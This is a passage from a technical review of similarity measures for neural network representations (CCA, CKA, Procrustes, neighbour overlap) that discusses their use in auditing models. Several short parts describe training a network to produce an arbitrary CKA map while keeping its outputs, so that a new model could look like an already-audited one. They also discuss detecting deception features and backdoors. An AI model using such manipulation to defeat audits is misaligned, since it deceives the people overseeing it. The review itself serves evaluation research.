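where xⱼ is the column for neuron j, and the score is Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. A direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the activity of the layer's neurons. In a test with artificial data, this score stayed fairly stable as Morcos and colleagues added noise dimensions, while the plain average fell sharply and SVCCA came in between.

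The score depends on which layer supplies the weights. In the cat neuron example, tripling the strength of the first network's cat neuron gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 0.75. If the second network supplies the weights instead, the score is still 0.5.

With this measure, Morcos and colleagues found that late layers were more similar across networks trained on correctly labelled photos than across networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Wider networks were also more similar to each other than narrow ones. Across groups of networks with different widths, similarity had a correlation of 0.96 with test accuracy, but width might raise both, so this doesn't show that similar networks are more accurate in general.

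### When a layer is as wide as the number of inputs

CCA is free to choose any weights, so it ignores all invertible linear maps. That makes it subject to the theorem of Kornblith and colleagues about layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. In symbols, let s be any similarity score that ignores invertible linear maps, so that

s(XA, Z) = s(X, Z)

for every invertible p × p matrix A and every Z. If X and Y are both n × p matrices of rank n, which is only possible if p is at least n, then

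s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

For layers this wide, the score can't distinguish a trained network from random numbers.

This is because any list of n numbers can be written as a weighted sum of n independent columns, so weighted sums of X's columns can reproduce every column of Y exactly. To prove the result, add p − n rows to each matrix to make it square and invertible, and call the results X′ and Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

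Centring lowers the limit by one, because the numbers in a centred column add up to zero. With three photos, any two layers that each have two independent neurons after centring get two canonical correlations of 1, so the example above needed a fourth photo.

Image networks easily reach the limit. An early layer with 16 channels, each covering 32 × 32 positions, has 16,384 activations per image, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. The limit is easier to avoid with language models, since ordinary text provides millions of tokens. But if an auditor has 500 examples of deceptive answers and takes one activation vector from each, CCA would give a perfect score to any two layers with 2,304 dimensions. SVCCA avoids this only if its first step leaves far fewer directions than inputs, since scores for unrelated layers rise well before the limit.

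### Centered kernel alignment

The alternative that Kornblith and colleagues proposed is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations and uniform rescaling but not other linear maps. In its linear form it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other, so the numerator adds up the squared covariances of all such pairs. The denominator ensures that a layer scores 1 when compared with itself.

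One way to understand the score is as agreement about which inputs are similar. The numerator can also be written as

‖YᵀX‖² = Σᵢⱼ (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ (YYᵀ)ᵢⱼ

XXᵀ is an n × n table of dot products between inputs. A large positive entry means the first network represents two inputs similarly, and a large negative entry means it represents them as opposites. CKA multiplies the two networks' tables entry by entry and adds up the results.

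The cat example shows that the two calculations agree. Multiplying the cat neuron's column by each column in the second network gives 4 and 4, while the car neuron's column gives 0 and 0, so the sum of squares is 32. The other calculation compares photos. The first network represents "cat" and "car" as opposites, as well as "neither" and "both". In the second network, the opposites are "neither" and "cat", and "car" and "both". The only entries that are nonzero in both tables are those comparing a photo with itself, which are 2 in the first network and 4 in the second. Multiplying these entries for each of the four photos and adding the products gives 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 again. The denominator is 64, so CKA is 0.5.

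This makes CKA closely related to representational similarity analysis, which compares distances instead of dot products. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) notes that the two become equivalent with an extra centring step. CKA can also replace the dot product with another similarity measure, called a kernel. The usual choice is the RBF kernel, which falls towards zero as two inputs move apart. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that with a narrow kernel, the score mostly reflects which inputs are close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments.

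CKA is also a version of CCA that weights directions by their variance. Let uᵢ be the list of the inputs' positions along the first layer's principal component i, rescaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be the variance of that component. Let wⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the second layer. Then

mean squared canonical correlation = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / p₁

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, wⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Both formulas use the same overlaps between components. CCA counts them all equally, while CKA multiplies each one by the variances of both components.

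### One shared direction and fifty private ones

The two weightings can give very different scores. Suppose two layers share one direction, which has a variance of 100 in each. Each layer also has 50 directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other layer. Only the shared direction contributes to the numerator of CKA, which is 100 × 100 = 10,000. The denominator is 100² + 50 × 1² = 10,050, so CKA is about 0.995. One canonical correlation is 1 and the other 50 are 0, so their mean square is 1/51, or about 0.02.

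Other scores fall in between:

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.02 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of the variance | 0.02 |
| SVCCA, keeping ten components | 0.10 |
| Projection-weighted CCA, if each direction has its own neuron | 0.17 |
| Share of variance that linear regression can predict | 0.67 |
| Linear CKA | 0.995 |

The 99% rule barely helps because it removes only one of the 50 private directions. A 65% rule would remove all 50 and give a score of 1. Kang and colleagues keep ten components and call the result simply CCA, so a reported score is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers discarded.

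The CKA score correctly indicates that the two layers have nearly identical patterns of similarity between inputs. The dot product of two inputs depends mostly on the shared direction, because the contributions of the 50 private directions are small and tend to cancel. But the score does not show that a third of each layer's variance, and 50 of its 51 directions, have no counterpart in the other layer.

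The CCA score correctly shows that the layers share only one direction out of 51, but it doesn't show how important that direction is. If that direction's variance were 0.01 instead of 100, the CCA score would still be 1/51, while CKA would drop to almost zero.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that linear CKA and the mean squared canonical correlation both measure how well linear probes on two layers agree, on average, when each input is given a random label. Each probe is a weighted sum of a layer's neurons fitted to the labels, and agreement is the dot product of the two probes' outputs across the inputs. Averaging this over many random labellings and normalising gives linear CKA if the fit penalises large weights. If the fit instead penalises large outputs, it gives the mean squared canonical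 correlation (for layers of equal width). Reading out a low-variance direction takes large weights, so such directions hardly affect CKA.

An auditor usually cares about one property, such as deception, rather than the average over random properties. In the constructed pair, a probe would have a perfect counterpart in the other layer if its property lay on the shared direction, and none if it lay on a private direction. The auditor could not tell which case applies from either value, 0.995 or 0.02. Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for the agreement on a single chosen property, which would be more useful to an auditor who has labels for that property.

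### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple test for choosing between similarity scores. The test compares layers across several networks that differ only in their seeds. For a given layer in one network, a good score should be highest for the layer at the same depth in another.

The first test used ten small image networks with ten layers each, trained on CIFAR-10. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer in another network 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression. SVCCA managed 9.9% when the correlations were averaged and 15.1% when their squares were, and changing its cutoff didn't help. The test left out the output layer, so guessing among the remaining nine would be right about 11% of the time. CKA with an RBF kernel did as well as linear CKA when the kernel was wide, but fell to 80.6% when it was narrow.

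*Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) repeated the test on eight layers of the same kind of network, using 1,024 images. Linear CKA scored 94.4%, and a score based on the best rotation of one layer onto the other got 66.0%. CCA got exactly 12.5%, or one in eight, with no variation between runs. The width theorem would predict that CCA can't tell these layers apart, because even the narrowest has 2,304 neurons, more than the number of images, if each position in the image counts as a separate neuron.

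CKA's advantage is much less clear in transformers. Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten transformers to translate English into German, and compared 12 sublayers at four different points within each. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, ran the test on the residual streams of five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The table shows how often each score identified the right layer, with a range over the four points for the translation models:

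| Score | Image networks | Translation models | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean square | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% | – | – |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% | 50% | 44% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% | – | – |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% | 16% | 7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% | 69% | 61% |
| Guessing | 11% | 8% | 8% | 4% |

All the scores did passably on the translation models, and plain CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. This is probably because all the layers had the same width and the 75,804 tokens far outnumbered the neurons in a layer. So CCA seems to fail on image networks mostly because their layers are too wide for the amount of data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) says that CKA has largely superseded SVCCA for comparing separately trained networks. This may be true of current practice, but the evidence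 for it is much stronger for image networks than for language models.

All of these scores do worse on GPT-2, probably because each layer only adds to the residual stream, which makes neighbouring layers very similar. Leask and colleagues did better by building a dictionary for each layer out of activations that its existing entries reconstructed badly. They labelled each entry with the text and token it came from, then compared layers by how much their labels overlapped. This identified the right layer 88% of the time in GPT-2 small and 89% in GPT-2 medium.

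Passing the test means only that the right layer scores higher than the wrong ones. Accuracy can be 99.3% even if corresponding layers have low similarity, as long as the other layers are even less similar. The test is still useful for auditing, because anyone moving a probe to a new model first has to choose a layer, but passing it is not evidence that the chosen layer contains the feature the probe detects.

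### What the networks had in common

Raghu and colleagues found that the middle layers of separately trained networks differ, but CKA matched these layers almost perfectly. The constructed pair shows that both results can be true if the networks share a few high-variance directions and differ in many others.

Kornblith and colleagues tested this more directly. By definition, multiplying a principal component uᵢ of the first network by that network's table of dot products, XXᵀ, stretches it without changing its direction. They multiplied the same uᵢ by the second network's table, YYᵀ, and measured how much this stretched and rotated it. The two tables had similar effects on the largest components, but only in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the layer. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 neurons, the shared subspace had about 10 dimensions, which matches the number of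 classes in CIFAR-10.

Kornblith and colleagues calculated CKA separately for the images in each class to check whether the networks were similar only because they had to separate the same ten classes. They used a wider type of network, and the results were similar to those for all images together. To some extent, then, images within a class that had similar representations in one of these networks also had similar representations in another.

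A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens instead of ten classes, so its last layers may share a much larger subspace. But a CKA score alone doesn't show how large that subspace is, since the constructed pair scored 0.995 while sharing only one dimension.

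## How a few dimensions or data points decide a CKA score

The two layers that scored 0.995 while sharing one direction out of 51 were an invented example. In trained networks too, a few directions, or even a few inputs, sometimes determine almost the whole CKA score.

### Deleting most of a layer

The last layer of the standard version of BERT, a 2018 language model, has 768 neurons and therefore 768 principal components. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted more and more of these components, starting with the smallest, and compared what was left with the full layer. They counted a change in a similarity score as detectable once it exceeded the average difference between two BERTs trained from different seeds. They also trained a probe on the remaining components to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With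 all the components, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

A layer with only 23 of its 768 components left still had about the same CKA similarity to the original as a second BERT did. With only those components, the probe lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

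Projection-weighted CCA did best here but failed the opposite test. Ding and colleagues compared layer 7 of one BERT with every layer of the same network and of a second one trained from a different seed. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 was closer to every other layer in its own network than to layer 7 in the second, so changing the seed had a larger effect than changing the depth. CKA did much better: the second network's layer 7 was closer than layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance was in between, and could distinguish layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

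It isn't obvious that a score should ignore the seed, because networks trained from different seeds can behave differently. Ding and colleagues therefore also tested whether each measure tracks differences in behaviour. From each collection of BERT representations, they picked the one with the highest accuracy on some task. They then checked whether the representations furthest from it, according to each measure, also differed most from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect:

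| What varied | Task | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

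Procrustes distance is the most consistent measure, but not by a wide margin. The third row, the most relevant to auditing, covers 100 copies of one BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures detected some of this variation from activations on ordinary sentences alone, and CKA detected the least. None of the measures was much use in the last two rows.

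### Squares and sums

Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two layers after rotating one of them to fit the other as closely as possible. For centred representation matrices X and Y of equal width, its square is

min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖∗

where the minimum is over all rotations Q (including reflections), and the nuclear norm ‖M‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The singular values of YᵀX show how strongly the two layers vary together along each of a series of paired directions. Procrustes distance adds these values up. The numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖², adds up their squares, so large values count for far more.

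Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out the consequences. Suppose the second layer is a copy of the first, except that noise of equal variance replaces principal component k. With λᵢ as the variance of component i, the scores are approximately

CKA = Σ λᵢ² (without k) / Σ λᵢ² (all components)

Bures similarity = Σ λᵢ (without k) / Σ λᵢ (all components)

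Normalised Bures similarity is the nuclear norm of YᵀX divided by ‖X‖‖Y‖. It contains the same information as Procrustes distance between layers scaled to the same size. Some researchers convert it to an angle and rescale that to run from 0 to 1, which makes it more sensitive to small differences. For a layer with three components that carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the variance, the formulas give:

| Component replaced by noise | CKA | Bures similarity | Angular Procrustes score |
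|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of variance | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 30% of variance | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 10% of variance | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The same arithmetic explains the BERT result. If we delete components instead of replacing them, CKA is the square root of the share of Σλᵢ² that remains. In either layer of the invented example, deleting all fifty small directions lowers CKA only to 0.998 but lowers Bures similarity to 0.82.

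Cloos and colleagues also tested what a high score guarantees by adjusting random noise step by step to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they checked whether a decoder could recover facts about the task, such as whether the monkey had to attend to colour or to motion. For one set of recordings, the artificial data reached a CKA close to 1 while carrying less of this information than the real recordings. The score at which the information appeared also depended on the measure and the data. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for one set of recordings, but another required 0.8, so a fixed cutoff for "similar" makes little sense.

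When they optimised CKA and Procrustes scores together, a high Procrustes score forced CKA to be high, but a high CKA left a wide range of Procrustes scores possible. They tested this on only one dataset, but Harvey and colleagues proved a similar result that holds in general. If the Procrustes distance between two suitably normalised layers is small, linear probes on them must agree well on average. Good average agreement guarantees a small Procrustes distance only if the differences between the layers are concentrated in a few directions.

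### Moving part of the data

CKA can also be very low for layers that seem equivalent. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a layer X and a copy in which some of the inputs stay where they are and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. They proved that as c grows, the CKA between X and the copy tends to

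ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / mean‖x‖² × √PR

This limit comes about because the gap between the two groups eventually dwarfs everything else in the copy. The copy's table of dot products then records only which group each input belongs to, so the score depends on how prominent that grouping already was in X. The factors are:

- ρ is the fraction of inputs that stay put. The first factor is 1 if half of them do, and close to 0 if very few do.
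- m is the average activation vector, in X, of the inputs that stay put. Since X is centred, the second factor compares the group's distance from the overall centre with the size of a typical activation vector, both squared.
- PR is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², which counts how many directions effectively carry the variance. It is 1 if a single direction has all of it, and equals the width of the layer if every direction has the same amount. Spreading the variance out shrinks CKA's denominator relative to the total variance, so it raises the limit.

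It doesn't matter which group we move, because centring leaves only their relative positions. Suppose a layer represents ten equally common classes as tight clusters, all the same distance apart. The variance is spread evenly over nine directions, so PR is 9. If we move one class far away and let ρ be its share of the inputs, the limit is 1/9 × 1 × 3, or one third.

The classes may still be exactly as easy to separate. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum w·x with a threshold. If the direction of movement v is perpendicular to w, then w·(x + cv) = w·x for every input, so the classifier gives the same answers with the same margins. Davari and colleagues tried this on the last layer before the output of an image network, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos. They moved one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA quickly fell to about 0, but the same linear classifier got more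 than 90% of the photos right both before and after the move.

Moving a single input far enough can bring CKA close to zero. With 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 1/10,000. If the input started at a typical distance from the centre and PR is 100, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved relative to each other. The distance has to be extreme. In this example, CKA falls to about 0.7 when the input is 32 times as far from the centre as a typical one, and to about 0.1 when it is 100 times as far. Davari and colleagues also needed a large distance when they moved one photo. But the massive activations in language models may well be large enough to do this.

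How much these examples count against CKA depends on what we want the score to measure. Moving a class far away does change the layer's geometry, and a later layer would be unaffected only if its weights ignored the direction of movement. A low CKA score correctly reflects this difference in geometry, but it doesn't prove that the networks work differently. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can compute exactly the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero. Networks can scale their features differently or store some of them more than once, and CKA is sensitive to both.

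### Scores made to order

Davari and colleagues also compared three copies of an image network. One learned to classify CIFAR-10 photos, one memorised random labels for them, and one was untrained. In the early layers, CKA between the first network and each of the others was relatively high, but the filters looked completely different and linear probes on these layers differed in accuracy.

A layer of random filters still preserves much of the information about which photos look alike, so the high scores probably reflect the photos more than anything the networks learned. The size of the effect may depend on the architecture, since Kornblith and colleagues found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks with a different architecture.

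Davari and colleagues trained a network to produce a CKA map of their choice, a grid that shows the CKA between each pair of layers. They started with a network that had an accuracy of 85.9% and trained it further to match the target map while keeping its outputs the same. Whenever accuracy fell too far, the procedure gave more weight to preserving the outputs.

| Target map | Accuracy afterwards |
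|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |
| Pictures, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot | 85.3–85.7% |

Accuracy on distorted photos hardly changed either. In a vision transformer, making all the layers dissimilar lowered accuracy more, from 88.7% to 85.2%, but making them similar barely lowered it.

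Davari and colleagues then examined the network whose layers they had made as similar as possible. In its last hidden layer, a group of photos from one class had moved far away from all the others. Training had produced the same kind of shift that the theorem uses, although the objective didn't require moving any photos.

This was deliberate manipulation, and ordinary training does not optimize for a particular map. Such manipulation matters for auditing because a developer might want a new model to look like one that has already passed an audit. Davari and colleagues only changed the similarity between layers of the same network, but the same method could presumably use another model's activations as the target. They advise particular caution when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models.

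### Blue backgrounds and white backgrounds

Dominant inputs also arise without any manipulation. In the CKA maps of very deep or wide image networks, long runs of consecutive layers often appear as a solid block of high similarity. The layers in a block share a first principal component that carries most of their variance, but this component differs greatly between networks trained from different random seeds.

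Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the blocks to a small number of images. Most photos had small values on the first principal component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger. These dominant photos had blue backgrounds for the network trained from one seed and white backgrounds for the network trained from another. An image filled with the same shade of blue activated the first network even more strongly, while a plain white image had much less effect on it.

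When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant photos, the blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one network, leaving out 1% was enough. Removing the first principal component before computing CKA also made the blocks much weaker.

If one component dominates both layers, CKA is approximately ⟨u₁, w₁⟩², the squared overlap between the two layers' first components, and the other components hardly affect it. The score is close to 1 when the same few inputs stand out in both layers, as it is for layers within a block, and close to 0 when different inputs stand out.

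Two networks can therefore have a low CKA even when they share nearly all their directions. Suppose we swap the shared and private directions in the earlier invented example, so that two layers share fifty directions, each with a variance of 1, and each layer also has one private direction with a variance of 100. Their CKA is then 50/10,050, or about 0.005.

The dominant component doesn't seem necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component carried more than 20% of a layer's variance. The blocks disappeared, accuracy did not drop, and networks trained from different seeds became more similar. But they mostly studied large networks trained on small image collections and left open whether the same happens in language models.

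### What the dominant directions do in language models

Some language models concentrate their variance even more. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2 small. Replacing the values along those directions with their averages did not noticeably harm the model's predictions. Small pushes along the eight highest-variance directions changed the predictions about a fifth as much as pushes of the same size in random directions.

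The average values matter. Quemy thinks these directions correspond to massive activations, and other researchers have found that setting those to zero destroys a model's performance. But CKA first subtracts each neuron's average, so in this layer it would mainly compare variation that GPT-2 barely uses.

Useful information is spread across most of the final layer's directions. Quemy found that each of six models needed 70–90% of them to predict text within 5% of its original score on a standard measure, whether or not a few directions dominated the variance. Rare words accounted for most of this requirement, while many common words needed only eight dimensions.

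Variance is more concentrated in some models and layers than in others. In Quemy's measurements, the participation ratio was 1.02 to 1.09 in the middle layers of three Qwen models, but 19 to 31 in their final layers. In Pythia-70m it was at least 41 in every layer tested. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) also found that models with very large activations in their middle layers need only one or two components there to reach 50–90% of the variance, while models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds.

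*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports milder concentration. On average, the largest dimension carried about 9% of the variance, and the top five about 19%. It measured individual dimensions rather than principal components, so a dominant direction spread over many dimensions would show up less clearly. Still, we can't assume every language model has this problem.

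### The case for large components

Davari and colleagues mainly object to using CKA as the only measure. They accept that many applications may never encounter the changes they studied.

There are also good reasons to give large components more weight. Simple linear models learn along the highest-variance directions first, and Kornblith and colleagues cite similar results for very wide networks. They also point out that distances between activations, which depend mostly on large components, are useful in practice. Style transfer, for example, uses a network's activations to repaint a photo in the style of a painting.

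The BERT benchmark results partly support this defence. CKA was the best of the three measures at tracking differences between layers, and the worst at tracking deleted components and differences between fine-tuning seeds. It seems well suited to finding roughly corresponding layers but poorly suited to checking that nothing important differs between them.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that CKA and Procrustes distance were never meant to establish that two systems use the same mechanism. On this view, many of the problems come from inferring more from the score than it supports.

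### Checks on a CKA score

The easiest check is to compute each layer's participation ratio, which summarizes how its variance is distributed across directions. In the example that scored 0.995, the ratio is only 2.2 for layers with 51 directions, a clear warning that a few directions may decide the score. If the ratio is close to 1 in both layers, CKA compares little more than one direction in each.

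Another check is to compute CKA again without the largest principal components. This lowers the score of 0.995 to 0 and raises the score of 0.005 in the reversed example to 1. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of robustness in language models, removes the five highest-variance dimensions before computing CKA. Removing principal components is safer, since a dominant direction may be spread over many dimensions. There is no correct number to remove, and the largest components may contain real agreement, such as the roughly ten dimensions shared by two image classifiers in Kornblith and colleagues' study. It is best to report the score with zero, one, five and ten components removed.

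A few inputs can also decide the score. To check for this, auditors can recompute CKA without the 1% of inputs that have the largest values on the first component, then without the top 10%. They should read these inputs before discarding them, because an input that produces extreme activations may itself be worth investigating.

A second measure also helps, and Procrustes distance is a good choice because it gives smaller components more weight. But it can also miss a single important feature. Suppose a property such as deception has its own principal component in one model, with a share s of the variance, and the other model has only noise in its place. From the formulas of Cloos and colleagues, CKA is then 1 − s² × PR, where PR is the participation ratio, and Bures similarity is 1 − s. If s is 1% and PR is 10, CKA is 0.999 and Bures similarity is 0.99. An auditor wouldn't notice the missing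 feature from either score and would have to test for the property directly.

Ding and colleagues suggest a test for what a measure can miss, which they call a counter-audit. Researchers collect models that differ in a known way and check whether the measure reflects the difference. For example, one model might have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misclassify certain inputs. If its CKA with a clean model is as high as the CKA between two clean models, a high CKA is no evidence that another model is free of such backdoors.

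## Chance levels, layer search and benchmarks for similarity scores

Two networks can get a high CKA score even if their representations are unrelated. The score depends partly on the number of inputs and the width of the layers, so 0.5 may be strong evidence of similarity in one study and no higher than chance in another. To interpret a score, we need to know its chance level, or null baseline, which is the average score of two unrelated representations.

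### Why unrelated layers score above zero

Suppose we fill two n × d matrices with independent random numbers that have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Columns from different matrices are unrelated, but with a limited number of inputs their covariances won't be exactly zero. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove that each squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1). The numerator of CKA adds up d² of these, which gives about d²/n. The denominator compares each matrix with itself. It contains d variances of about 1, plus the chance covariances between different columns, which again add up to about d²/n. The chance level is therefore about

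(d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d/(n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.5 for layers with 1,024 neurons and 0.8 for layers with 4,096.

We can get the same result from the tables of dot products between inputs, which CKA compares entry by entry. An input always has a large positive dot product with itself, so the diagonals of the two tables agree even if the networks are unrelated. In the random matrices, each diagonal entry is about d, while the other entries are typically about √d in size. The squares add up to nd² on the diagonal and n²d elsewhere, so the diagonal's share of the total is d/(n + d), the chance level.

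Width also inflates the scores of networks whose representations are partly similar. Suppose two layers would have a CKA of 0.25 with unlimited inputs, and their variance is spread evenly over all directions. With only 1,024 inputs, they score about 0.63 at a width of 1,024 and 0.85 at a width of 4,096.

Real layers rarely spread their variance so evenly, so the chance level is usually lower than the number of neurons suggests. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that if we shuffle the inputs of one network, the average CKA is exactly √(PR₁ × PR₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and PR₁ and PR₂ are the two layers' participation ratios on those inputs. If both ratios are 20, the chance level with 1,024 inputs is only 0.02, however many neurons the layers have. Layers with a few dominant directions therefore have a low chance level, although CKA's other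 problems still apply to them.

### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours on which two networks agree, averaged over all inputs. Suppose one network places a photo of a beagle closest to photos of another beagle, a labrador and a wolf, while a second network places it closest to the same beagle and labrador photos and a photo of a cat. With k = 3, the overlap for this photo is 2/3. The score depends only on the order of the distances from each input, not on their size.

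If the networks are unrelated, each neighbour in one network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in the other, so this is the chance level. It doesn't depend on the width of the layers:

| Inputs | CKA, width 256 | CKA, width 1,024 | CKA, width 4,096 | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
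| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Representational similarity analysis also has a chance level near zero. It correlates the distances between different inputs, so the diagonal plays no part.

Overlap scores from datasets of different sizes aren't directly comparable, even when the chance level is low. Shi and colleagues measured the overlap between vision and language models with k = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photos. As the sets grew, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it rose from about 2 to 14 times the chance level. The ten nearest neighbours among 16,384 photos are much closer to the original photo than the ten nearest among 256, so the larger set tests whether the networks agree on finer distinctions. The overlap between Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds hardly changed. When k grew in proportion to the number of photos, the scores for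 k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other. A reported overlap is therefore hard to interpret without both k and the size of the dataset.

### The best of many layers

Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. For models with 24 and 32 layers, that means 768 comparisons. Suppose the models are unrelated and their scores vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of four independent scores would average 0.51, and the highest of 768 would average about 0.53. Deeper models can therefore look more similar to other models just because they have more layers.

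Scores for neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces this effect. But a search also favours layers with a high chance level, and this may well matter more.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction for both width and layer search that works with any similarity score:

1. Compute the statistic that the study will report, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
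2. Shuffle the inputs of the second network, so that the first network's activations for one photo are paired with the second network's activations for another. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compute the statistic again, including the search for the best layers. Repeat this with at least 200 different shuffles.
4. Sort the real score and the shuffled scores together, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
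5. If the real score s is above τ, report (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise report zero.

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.17 if the threshold is 0.52, but 0.58 if the threshold is 0.05.

Repeating the whole search in step 3 is important. If we calibrated each of the 768 pairs separately, about 5% of them, or 38, would pass their thresholds by chance, and taking the maximum would select the highest-scoring of these. In simulations with unrelated networks, scores still rose with the number of layers under separate calibration, but not when the maximum was calibrated.

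Shuffling is a fairly lenient test because it destroys all correspondence between the two networks, including any similarity that comes from their shared inputs. The rotated layers that Gurnee and colleagues used as a baseline for neurons keep that similarity, so they are harder to beat.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across different training objectives and kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence was that more capable language models had higher neighbour overlap with vision models. They measured this overlap by giving pictures to the vision model and the pictures' captions to the language model.

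Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. They paired 12 language models with 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs, and took the highest score over all layers for each pair. The width of the layers ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. They then correlated the scores with the capability of the language model:

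| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA without the diagonal (debiased) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The pattern was similar for videos, though neighbour overlap rose clearly with the language model's capability only for the larger video models.

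These results still show some similarity between vision and language models, since all 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap. The increase in scores with capability mostly disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 remained.

Gröger and colleagues also argue that the networks agree on which inputs are close but not on how close they are. They base this on CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near zero. This is weak evidence, because such a narrow kernel sets nearly all off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix to almost zero, which leaves very little for the test to detect even if the networks do agree on distances.

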